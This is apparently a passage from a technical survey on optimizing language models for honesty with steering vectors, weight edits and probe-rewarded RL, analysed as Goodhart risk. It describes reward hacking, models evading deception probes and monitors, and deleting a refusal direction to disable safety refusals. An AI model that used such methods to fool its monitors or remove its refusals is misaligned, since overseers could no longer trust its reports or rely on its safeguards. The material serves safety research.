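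The third theorem covers cross-entropy, the average of −ln p for the tokens that actually come next in the data. For small α it rises by

½ · α² · (the variance of M, averaged over contexts).

The formula matches the KL divergence of a weak tilt because, if the model has learned the data perfectly, the rise in cross-entropy is itself a KL divergence, with the original model as the first argument and the steered model as the second. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. Their setting assumes a perfect model, which any change would make worse, so experiments are needed to show whether the conclusion holds for real models.

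In the simplified model, cross-entropy keeps rising with α. In a real transformer, it levels off because of normalization. Every attention and feed-forward block normalizes its input, so R(α) stays bounded while αv grows, and the direction of their sum approaches that of v. The final normalization removes the sum's length and leaves only its direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits therefore approach LN(v)·Wᵀ, which doesn't depend on the prompt. With a large enough α, an honesty vector makes the model give nearly the same next-token probabilities after every question.

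Experiments tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and on twelve concepts including lying, sycophancy, joy and mathematics. Each vector came from 500 positive and 500 negative texts, though the same patterns appeared with ten of each. The rise and fall of token probabilities matched the theory well at middle and late layers. At early layers, fewer of the tokens that steering promoted were related to the concept. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around α = 0 and flattened at large strengths in every model.

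The results for whole concepts were weaker. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked another language model to judge whether the concept was present. They report that the S-shaped prediction held more often than not, with less regular curves for lying than for joy. In some cases, the most likely token became a dash or a full stop. In others, the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which produced a false early rise that a stricter prompt largely removed. They had originally instructed the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. At α = 200, the most likely tokens under the "lying" vector included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", and a model that repeated such words would pass this test without lying.

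Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing α in two steps. The first step finds α*, the largest strength the model can take before it clearly degenerates, for instance by putting nearly all its probability on a few tokens or by ignoring the prompt. The second step picks the value between 0 and α* that makes the concept most present while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a set limit. The limits on degeneration and cross-entropy address extremal Goodhart directly. They protect much less against causal Goodhart, because a vector that only makes a model talk about honesty could score very well on concept presence while raising cross-entropy only modestly. The second step also maximizes a proxy, although adjusting only one number leaves little room to exploit it.

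### Good detectors can be poor steering vectors

*AXBENCH* is directly relevant to causal Goodhart because it measures both how well a vector detects a concept and how well adding that vector produces it. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. For steering, a language-model judge rated the output from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

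| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank changes to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (trained low-rank changes to weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
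| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means and the linear probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers the model more than twice as well. Both steer far worse than a simple prompt. Training a probe rewards any feature that separates the examples, whether or not the model acts on it. ReFT-r1 detects concepts equally well but steers much better, because its training also rewards a direction for changing what the model writes.

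The gap between prompting and steering widened with model size. Prompting's average score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for difference of means stayed near 0.24. It is uncertain how far this applies to honesty. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically generated labels, which they say lean towards individual words, and getting a model to mention a topic is easier than making it honest. A model with a reason to deceive might also ignore an instruction to be honest, while a steering vector could still change its behaviour.

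*AXBENCH* also contains evidence of extremal failure, in which activations leave their usual range. Wu and colleagues set α to a steering factor multiplied by the concept's highest reading in the evaluation texts. A factor of 1 therefore adds as much along v as the strongest natural example contained, on top of what was already there. As the factor grew, every method became steadily worse at following instructions. In the earlier of the two layers tested in each model, the concept score rose and then fell, while in the later layer it mostly kept rising. This difference between layers is roughly what we would expect if steering near the output behaves more like the simple tilt, in which the target concept only gets stronger. Steering can still be unsafe when the reading along v stays within its normal range, because h + αv can combine v with the rest of h in an unusual way.

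### Side effects and backfiring

A vector that changes its target behaviour may also change others. Siu and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination, bias or refusals in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and measured the effects on nine areas of behaviour. Three of their five methods add a vector, and the other two remove or reset a direction. Social behaviour, which includes sycophancy and attempts to prolong conversations, worsened most, with declines of up to 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political views by as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. Scores on reasoning tests moved by less than 2% on average, so an experimenter who checked only those would have missed nearly all of these side effects.

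Hallucination is the target closest to honesty in this benchmark, and the results depend heavily on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, two additive methods improved accuracy on factual questions by roughly half. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average, even though Siu and colleagues had picked each layer and strength for its performance on validation data. Removing the 0.1 limit on KL divergence made steering stronger but often more than doubled its side effects. Applying the vector only to prompts that resembled the intended ones usually gave a better trade-off. Even then, steering Llama not to contradict the supplied text made it more biased and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

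Other audits find that steering interferes with refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering changed the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and that the effect grew with model size. The vectors also made models refuse harmless requests more often. Removing the part of each vector that overlapped with refusal reduced the problem but did not fully restore the original level of safety.

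Even beneficial side effects can show how little control the experimenter has over what a steering vector changes. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) studied vectors added during fine-tuning to keep a model from picking up an unwanted trait. In all three models, steering for hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points, far more than it reduced hallucination. Steering for sycophancy caused small shifts whose direction varied with the model and the safety test. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge exam questions, hardly changed in either case.

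Steering may also do little for qualities a model already shows. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) steered two models towards 53 traits and had a language model score the results from 0 to 100. Nine traits related to carrying out tasks, including "ethical", were already strong without steering, and the vectors raised them by an average of only 2 to 4 points. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy gained the most. If honesty behaves like the task-related traits, an experimenter would need a large α to see any change, and would have to accept all the KL divergence it causes. The paper also applied vectors in pairs. Some traits that responded well separately both collapsed when combined, though this never happened when one of the two was already a default.

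Some of the side effects seem to come from parts of the vector that aren't needed for its intended effect. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) optimized steering vectors to remove the component that harmed safety. The new vectors produced an average of 88% of the original vectors' intended change in behaviour in one model, and 105% and 113% in two others. This method requires an optimization step that a plain difference of means doesn't.

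## Small weight edits, and when tuning an edit becomes a search

A weight edit makes a change similar to a steering vector's, but it lasts because it is written into the model's parameters, while a steering vector has to be added each time the model runs. In its simplest form, the edit is computed from a formula that doesn't use a probe score. But the experimenter still has to make some choices, such as which layer to edit and how strongly. The more of these choices the experimenter tunes against a score, the more the edit resembles a search.

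### Deleting a direction

Let v be a direction of length 1 and W a matrix that writes into the residual stream. To delete v from the matrix's output, the edit replaces W with

W′ = W − vvᵀW.

If the experimenter does this to every matrix that writes into the stream, including the token embeddings and any bias terms, no layer can write along v. W′ is the closest matrix to W, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries, among all matrices whose output has no component along v. The parts of the output perpendicular to v stay the same. Repeating the edit changes nothing because the component along v is already zero, so there is nothing left to optimize.

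The best-known example concerns refusal. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that deleting one direction suppresses a chat model's refusals of harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones (described in *Minionese*, 2026, a benchmark of safety across languages). They found such a direction in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and editing the weights to remove it disabled refusal with little effect on other abilities.

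To make a model more honest, one would delete a direction v for deception. This disables any probe that reads along v. If the probe computes σ(h·w) and w is parallel to v, it returns 0.5 for every answer, honest or not, so the experimenter needs another way to check the result. Deception may also survive in the many other directions that Boxo and colleagues found. Refusal is similar. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that the directions were geometrically distinct, and that other components of refusal remained after ablation.

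### Writing a new output for one input

ROME, a method for changing single facts, edits the second matrix of a feed-forward block. This matrix receives a vector k, called the key, and returns Wk, called the value. For the prompt "The president of the United States is", the key k\* is the activation at the last token of the subject, "States". The edit should make the matrix return a new value u for k\* and change its other outputs as little as possible. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, state this as a constrained problem: minimize the average of ‖W′k − Wk‖² over keys from ordinary text, subject to W′k\* = u. The solution is

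W′ = W + (u − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*),

where C is the average of kkᵀ over the ordinary keys.

The matrix C⁻¹ makes the edit rely more on features of k\* that ordinary keys rarely have. Suppose keys have two independent entries with mean squares of 1 and 0.01, and k\* = (1, 1). The edited matrix maps k\* exactly to u with or without C⁻¹. Without it, the edit responds equally to both entries, and the average squared change in the output for ordinary keys is about 25% of ‖u − Wk\*‖². With C⁻¹, the edit responds almost entirely to the second entry, and this average falls to about 1%.

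MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once and allows some error in each. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write its objective with two weights. With the new keys and values as the columns of K₁ and V₁, and the old ones to preserve in K₀ and V₀, the edit Δ minimizes

λ₁‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

This is a least-squares problem, so it also has an exact solution:

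Δ = λ₁RK₁ᵀ(λ₁K₁K₁ᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁.

For one new fact, the edit achieves a fraction rs/(1 + rs) of the requested change, where r = λ₁/λ₂ and s = k\*ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k\*. If rs = 4, it achieves 80%. As λ₁ grows without limit, the fraction approaches 1 and the formula approaches ROME's. As λ₂ grows instead, the formula approaches that of a third method, AlphaEdit. According to *HoReN* (2026), AlphaEdit first projects the proposed change onto the subspace orthogonal to the keys of a sample of preserved facts, so the outputs for those keys stay exactly the same.

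The usual way of finding u optimizes a score, though the weight formula itself does not. ROME and MEMIT find u by gradient descent, adjusting the block's output until the model gives the desired answer a high probability. That answer is chosen in advance, so an honesty probe's errors don't affect the search. If an experimenter replaced that goal with the probe score, the same procedure would search for the output the probe scores highest, and the formula would then store that output in the weights. An honesty edit can avoid the search by setting u = Wk\* + αv.

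### Adding the difference between two models

Weight arithmetic starts from complete fine-tuned models. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector as τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, the parameters after fine-tuning on a task minus the parameters before. The edited model has parameters θ_pre + λτ. Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the parameters in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

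*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) also describes combinations of the form τ_A + (τ_B − τ_C). The original parameters cancel in the bracket, which leaves the difference between two fine-tuned models. For honesty, one could fine-tune one copy of a model on honest answers and another on dishonest answers to the same questions, and then use

θ′ = θ + λ(θ_honest − θ_dishonest).

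Changes that both runs make, such as adopting the format of the answers, should roughly cancel.

Each fine-tuning run optimizes the parameters to make a fixed set of texts likely, and the subtraction and scaling involve no further optimization. Neither the texts nor the training objective depends on the probe, so the runs don't reward an answer because the probe scores it too highly. Faults in the texts still carry over into the edit. If the dishonest answers are also more theatrical, the weight difference will include theatricality, and a larger λ will magnify it.

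Unlike the ROME formula, this one has no term that protects other behaviour, and the weight difference usually spans every layer. Experimenters can add protection when they choose λ. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) aimed to reduce accuracy on a target task by subtracting its task vector, while keeping at least 95% of the model's performance on a control task.

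### Edits and steering vectors in one framework

Much of what experiments show about steering strength seems to apply to weight changes too. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both as changes to one linear layer:

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb).

Steering changes only the bias b, so it adds the same vector for every input, while a weight change adds m₁ΔWh, which depends on the input. A rank-one edit, with ΔW = vkᵀ, is therefore a steering vector whose strength is proportional to k·h and whose sign reverses when k·h is negative.

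The paper measures two effects of an intervention. Each query has two matched answers, one showing the target concept and the other its opposite. *Preference* is the logarithm of the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's. *Utility*, which is meant to capture whether the model still does the task, is the log-odds of their combined probability. Suppose the two answers start with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and an intervention changes these to 0.008 and 0.001. Preference rises from 0.69 to 2.08, which would look like a clear success on its own, even though the desired answer has become less than half as likely. Utility falls from −3.48 to −4.70.

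Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, low-rank weight changes (LoRA), and unrestricted changes to one feed-forward matrix in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. For all three, preference rose almost linearly at small strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. In some cases a small change in either direction raised utility slightly, which is possible in a real model but not in the perfect one that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed.

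The proposed explanation is that the later layers can reliably process only activations close to those seen in training, which occupy a thin region of the space (a manifold). An intervention moves an activation along a line, and the further the line leads from this region, the less well the later layers can use the result. The paper represents this with a validity factor between 0 and 1. With α for the strength of any of the interventions, it is

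D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p),

where α₀ is the point on the line nearest to the usual region, and L and p determine how fast validity decays. The two measures are then

preference = (aα + c)·D(α) + b
utility = c′·D(α) + b′.

The constant a measures how well the intervention aligns with the concept. Utility has no such term, because the paper assumes that the intervention has almost no component along the direction that matters for competence.

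Under these formulas, raising α too far can shrink the gain in preference. With α₀ = c = 0 and p = 1, the gain is aα/(1 + α²/L), which peaks at α = √L, where validity has already fallen to one half. At three times that strength, the gain is 60% of its peak and validity is 0.1. This is extremal Goodhart with an explicit turning point, though the measured curves more often flattened than fell, which corresponds to p near 1/2.

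The formulas fit the measurements with R² above 0.95 in most settings, but this is limited evidence for them because the preference curve has nine adjustable constants (α₀, L and p take separate values for positive and negative strengths) and can follow almost any smooth S-shape. The check on test data also refitted the constants instead of using the old ones to predict the new curves. The measurements establish that the interventions have similar response curves, but not that distance from a manifold is the cause. The definition of utility also has a weakness, because it counts a fluent, relevant answer as a failure if it differs from both reference answers.

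Xu and colleagues also compared the quality of generated text on ten *AXBENCH* concepts, using the benchmark's combined score from 0 to 2. All the trained interventions in the table used the same objective, RePS, which is based on preferences between pairs of answers.

| Intervention | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 0.471 |
| Difference-of-means vector, untrained | 1.055 | 0.995 |
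| Trained vector | 1.555 | 1.641 |
| Trained LoRA | 1.653 | 1.401 |
| Trained change to one matrix | 1.636 | 1.416 |

Training mattered more than whether the intervention was a vector or a weight change. A trained vector did slightly worse than the trained weight changes on one model and clearly better on the other, and it beat the untrained vector by a wide margin on both. The test set had only eight examples per concept, so the smaller gaps mean little. The weight changes came from gradient descent, so the results are only indirect evidence about edits computed from a formula.

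### Damage from repeated edits

An edit by formula is a one-shot intervention, but people who use these methods to keep a model's facts up to date apply many edits in a row, and the model can break down. The number of edits this takes varies widely. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that with ROME, both the retention of earlier edits and the preservation of unrelated facts fell to zero within 25 edits on both GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. MEMIT showed no loss on GPT-J in the same test.

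MEMIT does worse in longer tests. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Bingqing Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 edits one at a time. Methods that ignore earlier edits typically degraded after a few hundred, while those that protect the keys of earlier edits lasted for thousands, though on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model MEMIT and AlphaEdit had both failed after 2,000. Computing all 10,000 edits together, as one least-squares problem, did not cause a collapse.

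The paper derives an update that makes the edits one at a time and reaches the same solution as the joint calculation, provided that the keys and the requested changes stay fixed. On Qwen3 8B, the edit success rate was 98.8% after the first 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. But on the CounterFact dataset, the same table shows a low score for whether unrelated prompts keep their original answers, 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. The table has no score from before editing, so it is unclear how much the first 1,000 edits contributed to the low score.

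Mingda Liu and colleagues, who wrote *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, trace the collapse to a feedback loop. In the simplest case, with C equal to the identity matrix, each edit changes the squared size of the weight matrix according to

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖u‖² − ‖Wₙ₋₁k\*‖²)/‖k\*‖².

The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the one it replaces. In their measurements, the search for u returned longer values as the matrix grew, which made it grow further. If each edit adds 0.1% to the matrix's squared size, the squared size doubles about every 700 edits and is about 22,000 times larger after 10,000. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* instead derives a linear upper bound for methods that ignore earlier edits, a logarithmic one for methods that protect them, and a constant one for its own method. The two analyses are compatible because the linear bound assumes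 that the requested changes have a fixed maximum size, and the feedback loop violates that assumption, as the paper acknowledges for models near collapse.

Rescaling every new value to a length measured on the unedited model breaks the loop. With this one-line change, Liu and colleagues made 20,877 successive CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B and still had 98% success, compared with 51% for MEMIT and 66% for AlphaEdit. But the score for leaving unrelated facts alone dropped from 90% to 60%.

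This accumulated damage comes from many changes interfering in one matrix. It is not a Goodhart effect, because nobody selects the edits for a high score, and each edit's target is exactly what the experimenter wants. Rescaling the values or recording the earlier keys prevents the damage, but a more accurate proxy would not. Conversely, a single edit can show severe causal Goodhart without damaging the model, if it raises the probe's reading but doesn't change the model's assertions.

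The two problems can combine. After 500 unmodified MEMIT edits, the activations for a thousand unrelated prompts had moved well away from their original region. A probe trained on the original model may score such activations incorrectly because of this representation drift. If an experimenter then uses the probe's score to decide whether the model needs another honesty edit, they are optimizing a proxy that the earlier edits may have made less accurate.

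### How much selection tuning adds

Most experimenters try several versions of an edit and keep the best. If they test k combinations of layer, direction and strength, their choice can carry at most log₂ k bits of information about the scores. That is at most 3.3 bits for ten trials and about 10 bits (6.9 nats) for 1,000. Best-of-n sampling involves a similar amount of selection but repeats it for every prompt, whereas the tuned edit is the same for all prompts.

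Whether 10 bits is a lot depends on how common the bad settings are. If one setting in a million would badly fool the probe, 1,000 random trials have at most a 0.1% chance of including it, but if one in a hundred would, the trials will almost certainly include several, and choosing the highest score will tend to pick one of them. Strength is the obvious danger because, when the probe reads the steered layer itself, the largest α on the list always gets the highest score, whatever the model writes. Comparing just two strengths, which uses one bit of selection, is enough to make that mistake. A limit on α, such as the one in the two-step rule of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, therefore matters more here than the number of trials.

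An independent behavioural test avoids this problem. To test honesty, an evaluator might ask the model questions that it answers correctly under neutral conditions, then ask them again with an incentive to lie, and count how often the answer changes. Steering can't improve this result merely by shifting the probe's reading.

The benefit is smaller when the errors are ordinary noise. Suppose that across 1,000 settings the true improvement in honesty is standard normal, and that the probe and the behavioural test each add an independent standard normal error. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning setting scores about 4.58 by whichever measure the experimenter used to choose it. Half of that is real:

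| Chosen by | Expected probe score | Expected test score | Expected true improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Behavioural test | 2.29 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Average of the two | 3.97 | 3.97 | 2.65 |

If the two measures have equal errors, choosing with either one leads to equally good settings. The measure not used to choose the setting gives an unbiased estimate of the improvement, while the one used to choose it gives an estimate twice as large. Choosing by the average of the two leads to a better setting, but then neither can serve as an independent check, so the experimenter would need fresh data and a third measure to find out how well the edit works. Testing on more prompts reduces sampling error, but not a probe's consistent overrating of certain settings.

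The behavioural test is also a proxy, and repeated tuning will favour settings that score well because of its errors. For example, if the test only counts changed answers, a setting that makes the model refuse to answer under pressure might score well or badly depending on whether a refusal counts as a changed answer.

Arditi and colleagues chose a refusal direction by its effect on behaviour, with a limit on side effects, in an early example of this kind of tuning. They computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at each layer and at several token positions after the request. With 32 layers and five positions, this gives 160 candidates, so the choice carries at most 7.3 bits of information. They ranked the candidates by how much deleting each one reduced the probability of a typical refusal opening on harmful requests. They accepted only candidates that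 induced refusal when added and whose deletion changed the next-token distribution on harmless requests by an average KL divergence of less than 0.1.

This KL limit is a pass/fail filter, so a candidate gets no extra credit for a divergence of 0.01 instead of 0.09. It rules out directions whose removal disrupts answers to ordinary requests, but it covers only the first token of each answer. It also doesn't restrict the model's behavior on harmful requests, which the edit is supposed to change. The refusal criterion is also a proxy, since a model can open with a phrase that sounds compliant and then decline.

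### Vectors trained with feedback

Gradient descent can replace slow tuning by trial and error. *Minionese* summarizes 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who used gradient-based search to look for refusal directions. They found cones containing infinitely many directions, all able to control refusal, rather than a single direction. If honesty is similar, many directions would change behaviour about equally well, and a search that also rewards the probe score could favour those that score well because of the probe's errors.

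The training objective can limit how strongly such a search optimizes for preference. Xu and colleagues propose SPLIT, an objective that sums two losses. The first is the ordinary cross-entropy on both the desired and the undesired answer, which keeps the model able to write either. The second is γ·max(0, t − preference), where γ sets its weight and t is a chosen target. Once preference reaches t, this second loss is zero and stops raising preference further. On Gemma 2, the trained vector scored 1.648 with SPLIT, up from 1.555 with the earlier objective. On Qwen, it scored 1.650, up from 1.641.

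Weight arithmetic can become iterative too. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) derives new vectors from the movements of earlier optimization steps and uses them to keep improving a merged model. Each addition depends on the earlier steps, even though it still looks like simple arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning can train a steering vector while the rest of the model stays frozen. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that training only these vectors matched the performance of fully RL-trained models on standard mathematics benchmarks. According to the paper, this supports the view that RL mostly amplifies skills the original model already has, though other tasks may need more capacity than vectors provide. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) also trained steering vectors with RL, using an objective similar to GRPO, which compares several answers to the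 same prompt and reinforces the better ones.

The result extends to image generation. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) trained steering vectors, initialized at zero, on a frozen Stable Diffusion 3.5 model. On test prompts, the vectors increased two rewards more than tuning the model's weights with RL did. One reward was for writing requested text correctly in the image, and the other came from PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer.

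The PickScore result matters most for Goodhart risk because PickScore is a learned proxy. A few vectors raised it more than full RL training had, so a small number of parameters does not guarantee weak optimization pressure. A single vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits of possible settings, compared with the 10 bits from 1,000 trials. If training scores 128 answers as pass or fail in each of 300 steps, up to 38,400 bits of information about the reward can influence the vector.

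These are upper limits, and training probably uses far less. The vector is also limited in which errors it can exploit, because it applies the same shift on every prompt. Learning a separate trick for each kind of question may be harder with one vector than with billions of adjustable weights. But one shift is enough for a trick that works everywhere, such as a confident tone that an honesty probe overrates.

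## Reinforcement learning with a probe score as the reward

When reinforcement learning can adjust all of a model's parameters, the model can learn a different way of raising the probe score for each kind of prompt. This requires only the score of each answer, not information about how the probe works.

### One update

In each update, the model samples several answers to the same prompt, and the probe scores them. Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The algorithm then converts these scores into advantages, which measure how well each answer did compared with the others. In RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), an answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the other answers, so the four advantages are 0.4, 0, −0.13 and −0.27. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Because of this division, four scores a tenth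 as far apart would give the same advantages. GRPO therefore pushes the model toward higher scores just as strongly when nearly every answer already scores close to 1.

The update then changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ · ∇ln π(yᵢ),

where η is the learning rate, G is the number of answers, and Aᵢ is the advantage of answer yᵢ. This raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. Since ln π(y) is a sum over tokens, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If answers that open with a certain phrase tend to score higher, the phrase becomes more likely, even if it has nothing to do with honesty. The model then samples new answers, and the process repeats.

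In an idealized version, each round is an exponential tilt towards high scores with λ = η. If the scores stay fixed, T rounds add up to a tilt with λ = ηT. For example, a model might give an honest answer half the time, with a score of 0.8, and an ordinary dishonest answer almost as often, with a score of 0.3. One answer in a thousand is false but gets an inflated probe score of 1.0.

| λ | Honest | Ordinary dishonest | Overrated false | Average score |
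|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 97.9% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.80 |
| 20 | 90.2% | under 0.1% | 9.8% | 0.82 |
| 40 | 14.4% | under 0.1% | 85.6% | 0.97 |
| 60 | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 99.7% | 1.00 |

Training works well early on because most differences in probe score are between honest answers and ordinary dishonest ones. Once those dishonest answers are gone, the remaining differences come mainly from the probe's error, which training then amplifies. Best-of-16 sampling from the original model would return the answer the probe overrates only 1.6% of the time, because it never samples from an already improved model.

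No gradient passes through the probe in this example. RL only has to sample the overrated answer occasionally. With 128 answers per round, a one-in-a-thousand answer appears about once every eight rounds at first, then more often as training reinforces it. Similarly, *SimHack* (2026) argues that a model that rarely reward hacks at first (earns reward without doing the intended task) may discover an exploit during training and quickly come to use it more often.

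This can happen very quickly if errors are already common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports GRPO runs in which the reward came from a flawed verifier, a program that accepts or rejects answers. Each run sampled only 320 answers. The verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five random seeds showed the same pattern. At the start, 56% of the accepted answers were wrong, so the reward mostly reinforced errors from the first round onward.

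The scorer can also get worse during training. In a summarization experiment, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a reward model became less accurate on the policy's own outputs as the policy moved away from its starting point. A growing share of advantages had the wrong sign, so training more often made better answers less likely and worse ones more likely.

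### Does the reward also change the activations?

A probe's score is computed from the model's activations, and training changes the model that produces them. RL might therefore raise the score by changing how the model represents an answer instead of which answers it gives. The example omits this possibility because it treats each score as a fixed property of the text.

Researchers disagree about how much pressure RL puts on the activations. If the probe reads the model in training, the average reward is J = Σ π(y)·s(y), where s(y) is the score of answer y, and both π and s depend on the parameters. Its gradient has two parts:

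∇J = Σ s(y)·∇π(y) + Σ π(y)·∇s(y).

The first part of the gradient changes how often the model gives each answer, and the second changes the scores of the same answers by changing their activations. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim et al., 2026) shows that standard policy-gradient methods use only the first part, because they treat the reward as a fixed number.

The second part matters when the probe is in the loss function and gradients pass through it. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes this kind of training with a frozen probe. The model's activations crossed the probe's decision boundary while its outputs stayed largely harmful, and a different linear probe could still have found the harmful feature.

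A change of coordinates illustrates why RL lacks this direct pressure. We can multiply every matrix that writes into the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix A, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, and every matrix that reads from the stream by A⁻¹. The stream now contains Ah instead of h, but the two changes cancel when a layer reads it. If the normalization only rescales a vector's length, the model gives the same probabilities as before. But the probe's readings can change. For a probe direction w of length 1, the reflection A = I − 2wwᵀ turns every reading h·w into −h·w, so a probe without a constant term that scored an answer 0.1 would now score it 0.9. Since ln π(y) doesn't change for any answer, the RL update doesn't push the model towards this reflection.

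Others reply that real updates change the policy and the activations together, because the same parameters determine both. An update that makes an answer more likely also changes how the model represents it. Each token the model writes also affects its later activations. If these changes raise the scores of certain answers, the next round reinforces those answers. The coordinate argument shows only that activations can change while the policy stays the same, but RL changes the policy.

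Drift in the activations has this indirect effect only when it raises some answers' scores more than others'. If it adds 0.2 to every answer's score, the advantages stay the same, and training doesn't reinforce the drift.

The evidence so far supports parts of both positions. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of this research, reports that Taufeeque and colleagues found substantial representation drift in ordinary RL with no probe in the reward. They trained models on coding tasks where copying a visible test case was the best strategy. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, though a new probe trained on the task still detected the copying perfectly. Adding a probe penalty to the reward didn't increase the drift. But in experiments that explicitly reward models for evading a monitor, some of the evasion can persist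 even when the original and trained models read identical text.

Prasad and colleagues read the scores from a frozen copy of the original model, which solves part of the problem. The score then depends only on the text, so changes in the trained model's activations can't raise it. But some text still scores higher than it should, so the example in the table would end the same way.

Commenters on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* disagree about whether RL with a probe as the reward is riskier than backpropagation through the probe. One guesses that RL is worse because evasion learned that way would generalize to more probes, while backpropagation would mostly disable that one probe. Someone in the discussion also points out that a reward model with a linear output layer is basically a probe on its final activations. On that view, the overoptimization that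 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2022 is already evidence about probes used as rewards.

### One probe in several roles

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used the same kind of probe to select answers, steer the model and train it with RL. The task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number exactly once. A program can check every answer, so the true goal is known exactly.

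They started from a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters, already fine-tuned on worked examples, and trained it for 100 RLOO steps with the program's verdict as the reward. Its accuracy on a 50-problem test rose from 28.6% to 53.5%. They then trained a logistic-regression probe on its layer 16 activations at the marker between the reasoning and the answer. On 406 new problems, the probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.98. A probe on a model three times as large had an AUROC of 0.974.

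That figure mixes easy and hard problems, so a probe can do well partly by recognizing which problems the model usually solves. The average AUROC within a single problem was 0.927, which is more relevant to best-of-n and RL because both compare answers to the same prompt.

The probe worked well for selecting answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 0.549 to 0.670. When Yeung and Ramaswamy kept only answers above a score threshold, which covered about half of the problems, 98% were correct. The probe's average score over the 16 answers to a problem had a correlation of 0.967 with the model's accuracy on that problem.

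Steering with the same probe direction had no clear effect. The direction was added to the activation at the end of the reasoning, with α = 1 set to the average activation length, and compared with a random direction of the same length. On 97 partly completed answers, accuracy was 0.577 without steering. At α = 1, it was 0.598 with the probe direction and 0.577 with the random one. The probe direction did 7 points worse than the random one at α = 0.5 and 3 points worse at α = 2.

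This was a weak test of causation. If the answers are independent, each difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the experiment could easily miss a 10-point effect. The experiment also added the vector at one token, after the model had finished reasoning. Steering at that point could affect which equation the model wrote down, but it couldn't improve the earlier search.

### The probe as the only reward

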